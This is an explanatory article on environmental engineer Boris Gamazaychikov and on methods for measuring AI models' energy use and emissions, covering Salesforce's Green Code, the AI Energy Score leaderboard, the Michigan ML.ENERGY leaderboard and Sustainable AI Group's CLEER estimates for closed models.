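# Boris Gamazaychikov and the measurement of AI's energy use

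## From building engineering to leading AI sustainability at Salesforce

Boris Gamazaychikov is an environmental engineer who measures how much energy artificial intelligence uses and advises companies on reducing it. Gamazaychikov is chief executive of Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal that launched in May 2026, and appeared under that title in June 2026 on *The Climate Briefing* (2026), Chatham House's podcast on climate politics. Gamazaychikov was previously head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells customer-management software, and helped create the AI Energy Score there, a public rating of how much energy AI models use.

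AI models run in data centres, which worldwide still get more than half of their energy from fossil fuels. It is hard to find out how much electricity a given model uses, because the companies that own the largest models publish little about it and have no common standard for reporting it. Gamazaychikov came to this problem after several years of doing similar accounting for buildings.

### Buildings

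Gamazaychikov has a degree in environmental engineering from the University of Maryland, according to *Boris Gamazaychikov*, a speaker biography from the investment firm Hg. No source gives the year of the degree. Conference biographies from 2025, such as AI-Pulse's *Boris Gamazaychikov*, mention more than a decade of environmental work, which would mean that work began in 2015 or earlier.

Gamazaychikov's first recorded job was managing the sustainable construction programme at the Pentagon. No source gives dates or lists particular projects. An undated briefing by Washington Headquarters Services, the Defense Department agency that runs the building, describes what such a programme involved. Its staff had to include sustainability in all standard design, construction and operations, and to meet the Silver level of LEED, the main American rating for green buildings. The building's energy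 bills came to about $1 million a month.

Gamazaychikov went from the Pentagon to Stok, a San Francisco consultancy on sustainable real estate. Living Future's *Boris Gamazaychikov*, a conference listing from 2020, describes him as a sustainability manager specializing in embodied carbon, the emissions from making a thing rather than running it. For a building, this includes emissions from smelting the steel, mixing the concrete and trucking both to the site, while heating and lighting count as operational carbon.

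Consultants count embodied carbon with a whole-building life cycle assessment. Stok's *Addressing Embodied Carbon* explains to prospective clients that the assessment follows each material through extraction, production, transport, installation and disposal. It also allows for how long the material lasts, so paint with a ten-year life counts five times in a building that stands for fifty. The client received a breakdown by the ten leading materials, a total in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per square foot, and two alternative schemes with the saving from each. The result depends a good deal on what the assessor leaves out. LEED gave points for a "whole building" assessment that needed to cover only the structure and the outer shell, but Stok advised clients to go further.

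Embodied carbon also has longer to warm the planet, because it enters the atmosphere before anyone moves in. In *Achieving Net Zero*, Stok estimated the embodied emissions of new American buildings at 300 million tonnes a year from 5.7 billion square feet, or roughly 53 kilograms per square foot, and projected that they would exceed the same buildings' operating emissions by 90 percent over twenty years. Reducing one kind of carbon can increase the other. According to Stok's *Whole Life Carbon*, a square metre of solar panel offsets the emissions from its manufacture in about 17 months, while 1,000 square feet of one foam insulation takes 11.4 years. Stok published these guides under the firm's name, but Gamazaychikov was one of the people who spoke publicly for it about embodied carbon. Stok's *3 Minutes of Brilliance* (2021) links to a video of 29 April 2020 in which he answers common questions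 on the subject.

### The move to Salesforce

That video is also the best evidence for when Gamazaychikov changed employers, since no source gives the date. The move happened between April 2020 and 8 June 2023, when Techstrong TV's *Green Code Initiative* (2023) introduced Gamazaychikov as head of the emissions reduction programme at Salesforce.

Gamazaychikov's earliest title at Salesforce seems to have been "Manager, Sustainability". It appears in the Getting to Zero Forum's undated *Boris Gamazaychikov*, which still describes only work on buildings. The next title was senior manager of emissions reduction. Salesforce's author page, *Boris Gamazaychikov*, describes that job as decarbonising the company's technology, from writing code to the cloud servers that run it. The promotion to head of AI sustainability has no exact date either. Material from February 2025 uses both titles, and AIhub's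 *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2025) used the newer one in June 2025.

### Green Code

In the Techstrong TV interview, Gamazaychikov said cloud computing produced about 52 percent of Salesforce's emissions, counting its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations. The usual remedies were more efficient hardware and cleaner electricity. Salesforce launched Green Code on 4 May 2023 to reduce emissions at an earlier stage, starting with the software itself (Salesforce, 2023).

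It was mainly a four-part guide for people who build software. Designers were to cut needless steps and oversized images, and architects were to reuse existing components and cap runaway processes. Programmers were to write code that needs less computing for the same result, which Gamazaychikov compared to choosing the route that burns less petrol. Operations staff were to run workloads in regions with cleaner grids or at hours when solar power is plentiful. Gamazaychikov also favoured making the low-carbon setting the default, as cafés do when they serve oat milk unless the customer asks for dairy.

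Salesforce tracked its progress with a metric called Carbon to Serve, the emissions of its data centres divided by the work its applications perform. The company reported a fall of 26 percent since 2020. Gamazaychikov said this beat a goal of 10 percent a year, but whether it did depends on how many years are counted. A cut of 10 percent a year compounds to 19 percent over two years, which the reported fall exceeds, and to 27 percent over three, which it narrowly misses. Because the metric is a ratio, total emissions would still rise by almost half if the company's computing doubled while Carbon to Serve fell by 26 percent.

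The other figures in the launch announcement are weaker evidence about carbon. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, cut its cloud spending by 14 percent, and the "up to 60%" improvement for one family of apps refers to performance. It is also unclear how much of Green Code was Gamazaychikov's work, since the announcement quotes more senior executives and the interview uses "we" throughout. Salesforce followed with a tool for programmers in September, which it presented in *Cut Carbon Emissions with the Developer Carbon Dashboard* (2023).

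### How AI uses energy

By then generative AI had arrived and brought a new kind of software load. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict text. Training sets those numbers by passing huge amounts of text through the model over weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both happen mostly on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs.

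A model processes and generates text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Each token of an answer takes another round of calculation, so a long answer uses more energy than a short one. A large model also generally uses more energy than a small one. The energy used by a single request is conveniently measured in watt-hours (Wh). A ten-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes, and a thousand watt-hours make one kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill.

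In an undated Salesforce Q&A, Gamazaychikov said that training a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can take as much energy as 130 homes use in a year, and that running a model at scale can take even more. He therefore wanted two figures for the energy and carbon of every model, one for training, which a company calculates once, and one for continued use, similar to a car's miles per gallon.

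The scheme resembles a building assessment. Training corresponds to construction, whose emissions all come at the start, and inference corresponds to heating and lighting. Watt-hours per request make models of different sizes comparable, as kilograms per square foot do for buildings. AI also has embodied carbon in the literal sense, from making chips and building data centres. The proportions may differ, though. Stok expected the up-front emissions of new buildings to dominate for two decades, whereas the energy used to run a popular model can exceed its training energy far sooner.

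The way a company releases a model determines whether outsiders can measure any of this. Anybody can download the weights of an open model, so a researcher can run it on a GPU and record the power draw. A closed model runs only through its maker's service, where customers send and receive text but can't directly measure the electricity used.

### The strategy and its numbers

Gamazaychikov and Nyberg described Salesforce's approach in a post on the company's engineering blog, *Unveiling Salesforce’s Blueprint for Sustainable AI*. The post is dated 19 December with no year, but it is probably from 2023, because it describes Google's TPU v5p chip as brand new and Nvidia's H200 as forthcoming.

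The strategy starts with model size. Gamazaychikov and Nyberg ask whether a model that writes code needs to be able to write sonnets. They say CodeGen 2.5, a Salesforce model for programming, performs as well as models more than twice its size, but they give no test scores. They are more specific about hardware. By the team's own calculation, moving from one generation of Google's chips to the next made training 2.8 times as efficient, close to Google's estimate of 2.7. But the team measured efficiency as parameters per unit of training energy, and a model trained on less text will score better on that measure whatever chip it uses.

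The best-documented part concerns where the models trained. The method takes two lines:

energy = training time × power rating of the chips × PUE

carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the local grid

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. Using the chip's rated power is cautious, because chips seldom draw that much all the time. But the formula leaves out the rest of the server, and Gamazaychikov and Nyberg acknowledge that they had no manufacturers' data on embodied carbon.

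By this method, the initial training of Salesforce's models emitted 48 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The electricity used emitted an average of 136 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with a world average of 436, and the company estimated that choosing cleaner locations had avoided 105 tonnes. These figures are consistent, since 48 tonnes at 136 grams per kilowatt-hour implies about 350,000 kilowatt-hours, which would have emitted about 154 tonnes at the world average. Gamazaychikov and Nyberg also say that the models together emitted 11 times less than GPT-3. At the world average, the same training would have emitted more than a quarter as much as GPT-3, so much of the difference comes from cleaner electricity rather than the size of the models.

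The post lists sensible measures for the products themselves, such as storing answers to common queries and defaulting to the most efficient suitable model, but gives no figures for the energy any of them saved. It also treats initial training as by far the most damaging stage of a model's life. In the question-and-answer piece, which cites the blueprint and so must be later, Gamazaychikov gives more weight to the use of models and mentions work with the AI company Hugging Face on a standard rating for it, which became the AI Energy Score.

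*3 Ways Salesforce Uses AI to Drive Sustainability*, a second engineering post, by Gamazaychikov, Liu-Sontag and Nyberg, is dated 19 August, also without a year. The year is probably 2024, because the post cites policy principles that the blueprint lacks and does not mention the AI Energy Score. It mainly describes a system that forecasts customer traffic in each region and switches cloud servers on and off to match. Salesforce projected a saving of 1,128 tons of carbon in the fiscal year, more than twenty times what the initial training of its models had emitted.

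The same post claims 97.7 percent accuracy for the forecasts, after the engineers moved the predicted start of the peak by two standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 97.7 percent of values lie below two standard deviations above the mean, so the figure may reflect the safety margin the engineers chose more than the skill of the forecast. There is better evidence for a separate model of staff air travel, which had an error of 3.8 percent on four months of data not used to train it.

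### The Outlook, and the buyer's problem

Salesforce's *AI Sustainability Outlook* is a longer statement. It is undated, but the news it links to suggests that it was published in May 2025 or later. It does not name Gamazaychikov. It groups the earlier measures under "smart demand" (using AI only where a task needs it, and choosing the smallest model that will do), "efficiency" and "clean supply".

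Much of it is description. Salesforce says its small safety-filter models, which have 44 to 135 million parameters, are about 99 percent more efficient than the largest language models, but gives no measurements to support this. The company buys renewable energy, or certificates for it, equal to its yearly electricity use, but its computers may not run on clean power at every hour. For Agentforce, its main AI product, Salesforce says near the end that it is still "baselining and quantifying" the improvements, so readers cannot yet check them.

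Salesforce also concedes that it has no direct operational control over data centres or energy sources, and its customers are a step further removed. Companies conventionally sort their emissions into three "scopes": emissions from what they burn themselves, from the energy they buy, and from everything else in their chain of suppliers and customers. A business that uses AI inside someone else's software doesn't get an electricity bill for it, so the emissions fall in the third scope and the supplier has to provide the figure. That supplier may rent a closed model from another company, which may rent its servers from a third.

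The business does have a count of tokens. Luccioni told BetaKit, in *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*, that a company's internal dashboard may show how many tokens a team has used but not how many kilowatt-hours they took. To convert tokens into energy, the business would need to know how much energy the model uses per token on the chips that run it, and the data centre's PUE. To convert energy into carbon, it would also need the grid's carbon intensity. Salesforce could fill in its own formula because it had trained the models itself and the data centres' owners supplied the PUE and carbon intensity.

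## The AI Energy Score and its authors

The AI Energy Score measures how much electricity a model's chips use for a fixed amount of work, which is one of the figures a business needs to convert token counts into energy use. Its developers run models on the same type of GPU with the same inputs, publish the results on a leaderboard and give each model one to five stars.

### Origins and authors

The project began at Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, where Sasha Luccioni was AI and climate lead. Luccioni had left a research job at Morgan Stanley after noticing that companies were adopting AI with little thought for the climate, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*. Before joining Hugging Face, Luccioni also did postdoctoral work at Université de Montréal under Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, BetaKit reports.

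Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, another of the Score's authors, published the first scientific article to estimate the energy and emissions of training an AI model, with colleagues in 2019, according to *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026). Luccioni's later research also covered inference. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, cites a 2024 study in which Luccioni and colleagues measured ten tasks and found that models built for a single task differed significantly in efficiency from general-purpose ones. TWIML AI's June 2024 podcast interview, *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni*, covers that difference and Luccioni's plan for a rating to help people choose between models.

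The plan took its first name from Energy Star, the US Environmental Protection Agency's label for efficient appliances. An early web page, Hugging Face's *AI Energy Star Rating Project*, scheduled experiments for March 2024 and a launch for April. The page lists Luccioni, Yacine Jernite, Sara Hooker and Carole-Jean Wu among the participants, but not Gamazaychikov. The launch came ten months late. Before then, several members of the group proposed energy ratings for AI in a 2024 comment in the journal *Nature*. Salesforce (2025) linked to the comment when it announced the finished Score.

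In the later list of participants on the AI Energy Score page, Luccioni comes first and Gamazaychikov second, followed by Strubell, Hooker (then at the AI company Cohere), Jernite, Margaret Mitchell and Wu. There is little evidence of who did what. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *A Standardized Approach to Evaluating AI Model Energy Efficiency* describes the project as co-led by Hugging Face and Salesforce, in partnership with Cohere and Carnegie Mellon. Gamazaychikov's Hugging Face account uploaded energy data files for the leaderboard, and Salesforce contributed its own models. So the idea seems to have been Luccioni's, and Gamazaychikov probably joined after the first plan and became the project's other leader.

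### From a task to a number

The AI Energy Score documentation describes ten tasks, which the team chose from the most popular on Hugging Face. Five involve language: generating text, summarising it, classifying it, answering questions with words extracted from a passage, and rating how similar two sentences are. Three involve analysing images: classifying them, finding objects in them and writing captions. The other two are speech recognition and image generation.

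For each task, the team assembled 1,000 inputs, drawn equally from three existing datasets. The prompts for text generation average about 370 tokens. Software feeds the inputs to the model one at a time on Nvidia H100 GPUs, while a tool called CodeCarbon tracks the energy the GPU uses to prepare the input, read it and produce the output. The team repeats this ten times and averages the results, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, used 17.38 Wh for 1,000 text generation queries, or about 0.017 Wh per query, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for six seconds.

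The team splits text generators into three classes because they vary so much in size. Class A models fit on one consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory, class B models fit on one 80 GB H100, and class C models need several. The documentation gives limits of 20 billion parameters for class A and 66 billion for class B, but these look twice too high. The formula behind them uses two bytes per parameter, which is already the size of a 16-bit number, and then halves the total because the numbers are 16-bit. Without that halving, and with the same 20 percent allowance for overheads, the limits would be about 10 and 33 billion. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for instance, is in class A but would need about 34 GB at 16-bit precision. This doesn't change the energy measured, but it could mislead someone who uses the classes to choose hardware.

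### From a number to stars

The AI Energy Score's documentation gives two conflicting descriptions of how star ratings are assigned. One divides the range of energy use into five equal intervals, and the other gives each rating to a fifth of the models. The leaderboard's numbers fit the first description.

In image captioning, for example, the most efficient of the ten models used 45.75 Wh per 1,000 queries and the least efficient used 179.93 Wh. The range is 134.18 Wh, so each of the five equal slices is about 26.84 Wh wide.

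| Stars | Energy per 1,000 queries | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.75 to 72.59 Wh | 3 |
| 4 | 72.59 to 99.42 Wh | 1 |
| 3 | 99.42 to 126.26 Wh | 3 |
| 2 | 126.26 to 153.09 Wh | 0 |
| 1 | 153.09 to 179.93 Wh | 3 |

Microsoft's git-base used 74.71 Wh and so has four stars. If the stars went to equal numbers of models, each rating would have two.

A weakness of equal slices is that one very inefficient model can raise the other models' ratings. If somebody submitted a captioning model that used 400 Wh, for example, the five-star slice would extend to about 117 Wh, and the three models that now have three stars would get five without using any less energy. Something similar has happened in question answering, where the largest model used 178 Wh. There, t5-base has five stars even though it used 34.36 Wh, about 600 times as much as the most efficient model.

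The stars also don't measure quality. The most efficient text generator on the leaderboard is distilgpt2, a smaller version of a 2019 model, which few businesses would want to use for writing to customers. The documentation advises users to consider accuracy and speed as well as energy use.

Owners of closed models can take part without sharing the weights. They run the same test themselves, inside a sealed software package that checks they are using an H100, then upload the log files and attest to the results. The team expects owners to use their commercial settings, so the rating depends partly on the owner's honesty.

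### The Paris launch

Salesforce announced the Score on 10 February 2025, and the partners presented it that week at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The first leaderboard ranked 166 models, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). Salesforce said it was the first developer to disclose the energy efficiency of its proprietary models under the scheme, naming SFR-Embedding, xLAM and SF-TextBase.

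Their ratings were mixed. SFR-Embedding used more energy than any other model in the sentence-similarity task and got one star, and xLAM got two. TextBase-70B got five stars in class C with 1,722 Wh, though it used slightly more energy than each of two Llama models of the same size. Its rating benefited from the inclusion of Cohere's Command R+, which used 3,426 Wh and widened the range of results.

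The project's most quoted number is the ratio between the highest and lowest energy results, which Ebert and colleagues put at 61,848 for the February leaderboard. But that compares Command R+ generating text with a tiny model extracting an answer from a passage, and nobody chooses between those two. The ratio within a task is more useful to a buyer, and it was about 9 for image generation and 4 for captioning. In speech recognition, OpenAI's whisper-large-v3 used 86.68 Wh and whisper-tiny used 13.44 Wh, so a business that finds the small version accurate enough can cut GPU energy by 84 percent.

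In April, Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (2025) reported that providers of closed models had not yet submitted their commercial versions for scoring, though 15 of the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were closed. The post suggested that business customers ask for an energy score in their tenders and contracts. It also acknowledged that without closed models, the star scale doesn't cover the full range of models people use.

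### Reasoning models

According to its documentation, the AI Energy Score is to be updated about every six months. A post on Hugging Face gave September 2025 as the date for the next update, but it came out on 4 December. *AI Energy Score v2*, by Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, added reasoning as a new task. A reasoning model generates a long intermediate text, often thousands of tokens, before its answer.

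*The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that the team tested 40 open models. The prompts ranged from a question about who won a particular Super Bowl to complex mathematics. On average, models with reasoning enabled used 30 times as much energy as models that lacked it or had it switched off. Ebert and colleagues attribute this partly to the reasoning models generating 300 to 800 times as many tokens.

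Several models were tested in both modes, and the figures below combine the leaderboard with those that Metz and Bass report.

| Model | Reasoning off (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 547 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50 | 7,627 | 153 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 4.20 | 1,479 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,462 | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791 | 697 |

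All of these ratios are above 30, so the average probably compares one group of models with the other rather than each model with itself. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), the first version of the news report, gave the average as 100, and the next day's version gave it as 30.

The low figures in the "off" column are another reason for caution. DeepSeek's model has 70 billion parameters and used 50 Wh with reasoning off, while Llama 3, which is the same size, used 1,720 Wh to generate text in February. The cause may be shorter answers or a different way of splitting the model between GPUs, but no source explains the difference. The energy used with reasoning on is therefore better evidence than the ratio. It is large in absolute terms, at 7.6 Wh per query for the DeepSeek model compared with 0.017 Wh for Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning.

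Reasoning also weakens the rule that smaller models use less energy. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 8,504 Wh. SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, used 50% more. Switching gpt-oss-120b to its low setting cut its energy use by more than a third.

The newly tested models were not reliably more efficient at ordinary text generation either. SmolLM3 used more than twice as much energy as the older opt-2.7b, and Apertus-8B used 25 percent more than Llama 3.1 8B. But Hunyuan-1.8B used 45 percent less than SmolLM-1.7B, and Apertus-70B used well under half as much as Llama 3 70B.

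### Two scales on one leaderboard

According to the documentation, each update recalculates the stars of every model, old and new. The December 2025 leaderboard doesn't fit this description. Two models in class A show the discrepancy: Microsoft's phi-4, tested in February, has one star for 28.74 Wh, while Google's gemma-3-4b, tested in December, has four stars for 34.39 Wh.

The stars make sense only as two separate scales. The February ratings in this class fit a range from 1.31 to 28.74 Wh, with phi-4 using the most energy. The December ratings fit a range from 4.20 to 81.82 Wh, which covers only the models tested that month and reaches so high because of a single inefficient model. On the December scale, phi-4 would have four stars. Buyers can therefore compare watt-hours across all the models, since these are on the same basis throughout, but can compare stars only between models with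 the same test date.

No later update seems to have appeared by late 2026, although one was due in the middle of the year under the six-month schedule. By then Luccioni and Gamazaychikov had started Sustainable AI Group. The leaderboard is still a usable record of open models up to 2025, but it leaves out those released since.

### Test conditions and commercial use

The Score's results also differ from the energy a commercial service would use for the same queries. A GPU has to fetch a model's weights from memory for every token it generates. Commercial services handle many requests in a batch, so one fetch serves them all. The Score sets the batch size to 1 so that every model runs under the same conditions. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a Google paper, objects that this is probably unrepresentative and raises the energy per prompt. *Energy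 Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the same criticism of small-batch tests in general.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of seven model configurations on eight H100s, first under heavy load and then with one request at a time. Energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average with single requests. Because this ratio ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 across the configurations, the Score may not rank models correctly for a busy data centre, where two models with similar scores could differ considerably. Luccioni co-authored another study of this problem, *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), which puts a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 0.0011 Wh per request under optimised serving. That is about a sixteenth of the Score's figure for Llama 3.1 8B, though the prompts may differ.

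In another respect, the Score understates energy use, because it counts only the GPU to keep differences between servers out of the comparison. Anyone who wants the total has to add the processor, memory, networking and storage, then multiply by the data centre's PUE. Bahi calculates from Google's figures that AI chips account for 58 percent of the energy of a prompt, so total energy is 1.72 times chip energy. As a rough illustration, applying both this multiplier and the average batching penalty would leave about a quarter of the Score's original figure. A company would therefore need to adjust the leaderboard's watt-hours before using them in its carbon accounts.

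### The Michigan leaderboard

Mosharaf Chowdhury's team at the University of Michigan publishes a leaderboard whose test conditions are closer to commercial use. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced the leaderboard's third version on 4 February, with newer models, reasoning problems and Nvidia's B200 chips as well as the H100. The team released a toolkit for working with the data in March.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) describes the method. The researchers run each language model on vLLM, software that commercial services also use, and send it requests until the batch is as full as it will get. They divide the energy used in that steady state by the number of tokens generated. They repeat the test with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs to show developers how the set-up affects energy use. For some tasks, open models differed in energy use by a factor of 300, according to the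 University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026). The software can also search for the most efficient settings for a given use, though larger batches have the drawback of taking longer to run.

Michigan's figures share two of the Score's limits. They focus on GPU energy, and the team cannot measure closed models in their owners' data centres, although a company can download the software and test its own models. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) treats the Score as complementary. Michigan's data will usually be the better guide for a company that runs an open model on its own servers, because that company has to choose its batching and hardware. The Score is simpler to put in a contract, and it covers tasks such as speech recognition and text classification, where a small specialised model may replace a large general one.

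## Sustainable AI Group and its estimates for closed models

Sustainable AI Group (SAIG) launched on 13 May 2026 with Gamazaychikov as chief executive and Luccioni as chief scientific officer. In September it published CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, most of which are missing from the AI Energy Score.

### The firm

Gamazaychikov told Trellis that AI was moving much faster than other sustainability topics and that customers felt "really disempowered". According to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, Luccioni left Hugging Face after coming to think that research should serve users and the general public, and wanted to help companies understand and reduce AI's environmental impact.

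The founders chose Montréal partly for political reasons. Luccioni told BetaKit that it would be hard to start such a firm in the United States at the time, and the founders expected to serve both American and European clients from Canada. Luccioni also had ties to Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, having joined it in 2019. Mila (2026) announced a partnership with the firm the day after the launch. They plan to help businesses reduce the environmental impact of the AI they use and to look for joint research, but the announcement includes no specific project.

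SAIG sells advice, experiments and custom-built tools. Hemmadi (2026), in *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable*, gives the example of a client that wants to know the carbon footprint of its meeting transcription software. SAIG could design a test that covers different models and lengths of recording, then try open alternatives and compare their cost and accuracy. The first clients were in technology, finance and media. The firm was looking for companies that had not yet connected their strategies for sustainability and AI adoption.

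Some of SAIG's work is free. It plans to publish findings from client projects when the client agrees, and its founders had already written a primer on the resources data centres use and a list of questions for companies buying AI.

### AI video

Both founders also advised the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, on its report *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026). The report lists them among the seven members of its expert working group, which attended workshops and commented on drafts. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for the report.

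The report estimated that generating a 5.4-second clip with one video model emits 50 to 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent on the American grid, including a share of training and embodied emissions. That is about the same as a cup of coffee from a pod, according to Carbon Trust's *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions*. But in the report's case study, a production team generated more than 2,000 videos to make one short scene for a streaming series. At the same rate per clip, emissions for the scene would have been at least 100 to 200 kilograms.

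SAIG has since developed its own open-source tool that estimates the energy use of AI video. Trellis' *Sustainable AI tools, frameworks and best practices* listed it in August 2026 and named its backer as the GenAI Footprint Alliance, a group led by the French advertising company Publicis.

The Carbon Trust also cited an analysis in which 84 percent of AI use came from models with no environmental disclosure and 2 percent from models with direct disclosure. CLEER is SAIG's attempt to supply the missing information for text models.

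### How CLEER works

Sustainable AI Group (SAIG) published CLEER, the Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, on 29 September 2026 with a technical report, a dataset and an online dashboard. The method estimates a closed model's energy use from the measured energy use of open models that perform similarly. In its launch statement, SAIG lists four steps: testing, mapping, projection and distribution.

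In the testing step, the researchers ran more than 20 open models, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They made over 2,400 test runs and processed more than 425 million tokens. They varied the chips, the batch size, the serving software and the way they split each model between chips. These variations address the main criticism of the AI Energy Score, which sends a model one request at a time.

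Mapping pairs each closed model with the open models closest to it in observed performance, according to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*. In *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, written for the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Saporiti (2026) describes this performance as speed and says the figures come from the AI companies.

In the projection step, SAIG then places the closed model on power curves it measured for the open ones. A power curve shows how much electricity the chips draw at different levels of output. Dividing power by output gives the energy per token. For example, a server that draws 10 kilowatts and generates 5,000 tokens per second uses 2 joules per token, or about 0.56 Wh per 1,000 tokens.

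More than one open model and set-up can fit the same observations, so the last step produces a range of estimates instead of a single figure.

SAIG uses a separate method for Google's Gemini models because they run on Google's own TPUs, and no available tool lets outsiders measure the energy those chips use. SAIG starts from Google's published figure for chip energy per prompt and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed and other performance, published data on TPU power, and assumptions about Google's set-up. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and takes the range from the spread of the results.

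Google's figure dates from 2025 and describes the median text prompt in its Gemini apps, not a particular model. Any error in it carries over into every Gemini estimate. Comparisons between Gemini and Claude or GPT are less reliable than comparisons between models from the same company, because the Gemini estimates come from a different method.

### Findings

The dashboard compares models on chat sessions and on agentic sessions, in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor. SAIG based the sessions on public records of real use. Every model gets the same number of tokens, so the comparison measures energy per token and doesn't reflect that some models are wordier than others.

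By these estimates, the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold. Higher-capability models, such as Anthropic's Opus, Google's Pro and OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Haiku, Flash and Terra. Saporiti charted the data and found that Anthropic's models had the highest estimates, with a notable gap between Claude Opus 5 and the more powerful Claude Fable 5.

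The equal workload allows a fair comparison of energy per token, but it leaves out differences in how many tokens models need to finish a job. If one model needs twice as many tokens as another, its energy use relative to the other is twice what the dashboard shows. When models reason at length, this difference can matter more than the difference in energy per token.

For a given model, a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one used more than 100 times as much. Since the model is the same, these ratios mostly reflect how many tokens the sessions contain, and they would have been different if SAIG had chosen other sessions as typical. Bahi gives reference values of 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent and 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, a ratio of about 440. This ratio is larger partly because a chat session can contain several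 answers.

A company that uses both chatbots and agents should therefore be careful with "typical" figures. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) makes this argument for universities and other institutions, whose total energy use depends on the mean across all their tasks. Suppose 90 of 100 sessions are typical chats, nine are typical agentic sessions and one is a heavy agentic session. By SAIG's ratios, the ten agentic sessions would use almost four times as much energy as the 90 chats. Multiplying the number of sessions by the energy of a typical chat would miss most of the total.

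SAIG also compared energy with price. In about four in five pairs of models, the cheaper one had the lower estimated energy. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, the statistician Hadley Wickham (2026) calculates that Kimi K3, an open model, uses about 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. Wickham then assumes that a closed model at ten times the price uses ten times the energy, but acknowledges that this is a big assumption. SAIG's result gives some support to ranking models by price, but it doesn't show that energy rises in proportion to price.

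The fifth finding is that a model's release date has no meaningful relationship with its estimated energy use. This suggests that newer models don't automatically use less energy per token. They could still save energy if they finish a task in fewer tokens, or if a small new model is good enough to replace a large old one.

### From energy to carbon

The dashboard converts energy into carbon with the same formula Salesforce used for training. Its energy figure covers the AI chips, the rest of the server and a share of the machines kept idle in case demand rises. The default PUE is 1.45, an average for American data centres, and the default carbon intensity is 640 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

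Take an agentic session that uses 100 Wh at the servers, a round number chosen for illustration:

100 Wh × 1.45 = 145 Wh, or 0.145 kWh

0.145 kWh × 640 g/kWh = 92.8 g

Embodied emissions from the hardware and the data centre building come on top of the 92.8 grams, and cleaner electricity at the data centre would not reduce them.

The figure of 640 grams is based on the assumption that the data centre burns gas in on-site generators. Hemmadi notes that many large technology companies are turning to gas to power AI, so the assumption is realistic for some new data centres. The figure is high for a data centre that runs on an average grid. Wickham uses the American average of 348 grams and a PUE of 1.25, and cites published PUEs of 1.09 to 1.17 for Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

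| Assumptions | PUE | Grams per kWh | Emissions from 100 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIG's defaults | 1.45 | 640 | 92.8 g |
| Wickham's | 1.25 | 348 | 43.5 g |
| Lowest PUE Wickham cites, average US grid | 1.09 | 348 | 37.9 g |

The defaults thus give more than twice Wickham's result for the same server energy. Dashboard users can change both values, and a company that knows where its requests run should do so. The Swedish AI provider Berget AI calculates emissions for each customer request. According to its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a typical request to Kimi K3 on identical hardware emits about 0.4 grams in Sweden, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. Moving a request from Texas to Sweden could save more carbon than switching from a top model to a light one, if SAIG's average ratio of four between the two holds.

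### Accuracy

The mapping step is the weakest part of the method because a user can see how fast text arrives but not how many other people the server is handling. Suppose the 10-kilowatt server described earlier sends each user 50 tokens per second. With 100 users, it generates 5,000 tokens per second at 2 joules each, but with 20 users at the same speed and power draw, each token takes 10 joules. According to Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, energy per token can differ by a factor of ten for the same model on the same chip.

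SAIG's power curves help with this problem. On a given model and chip, each user's text usually arrives more slowly as the server takes on more users, so speed gives some indication of how busy the server is. But the inference works only if the open model resembles the closed one. Fast text may come from a small model, which uses little energy, or from a large model serving few people, which uses a lot.

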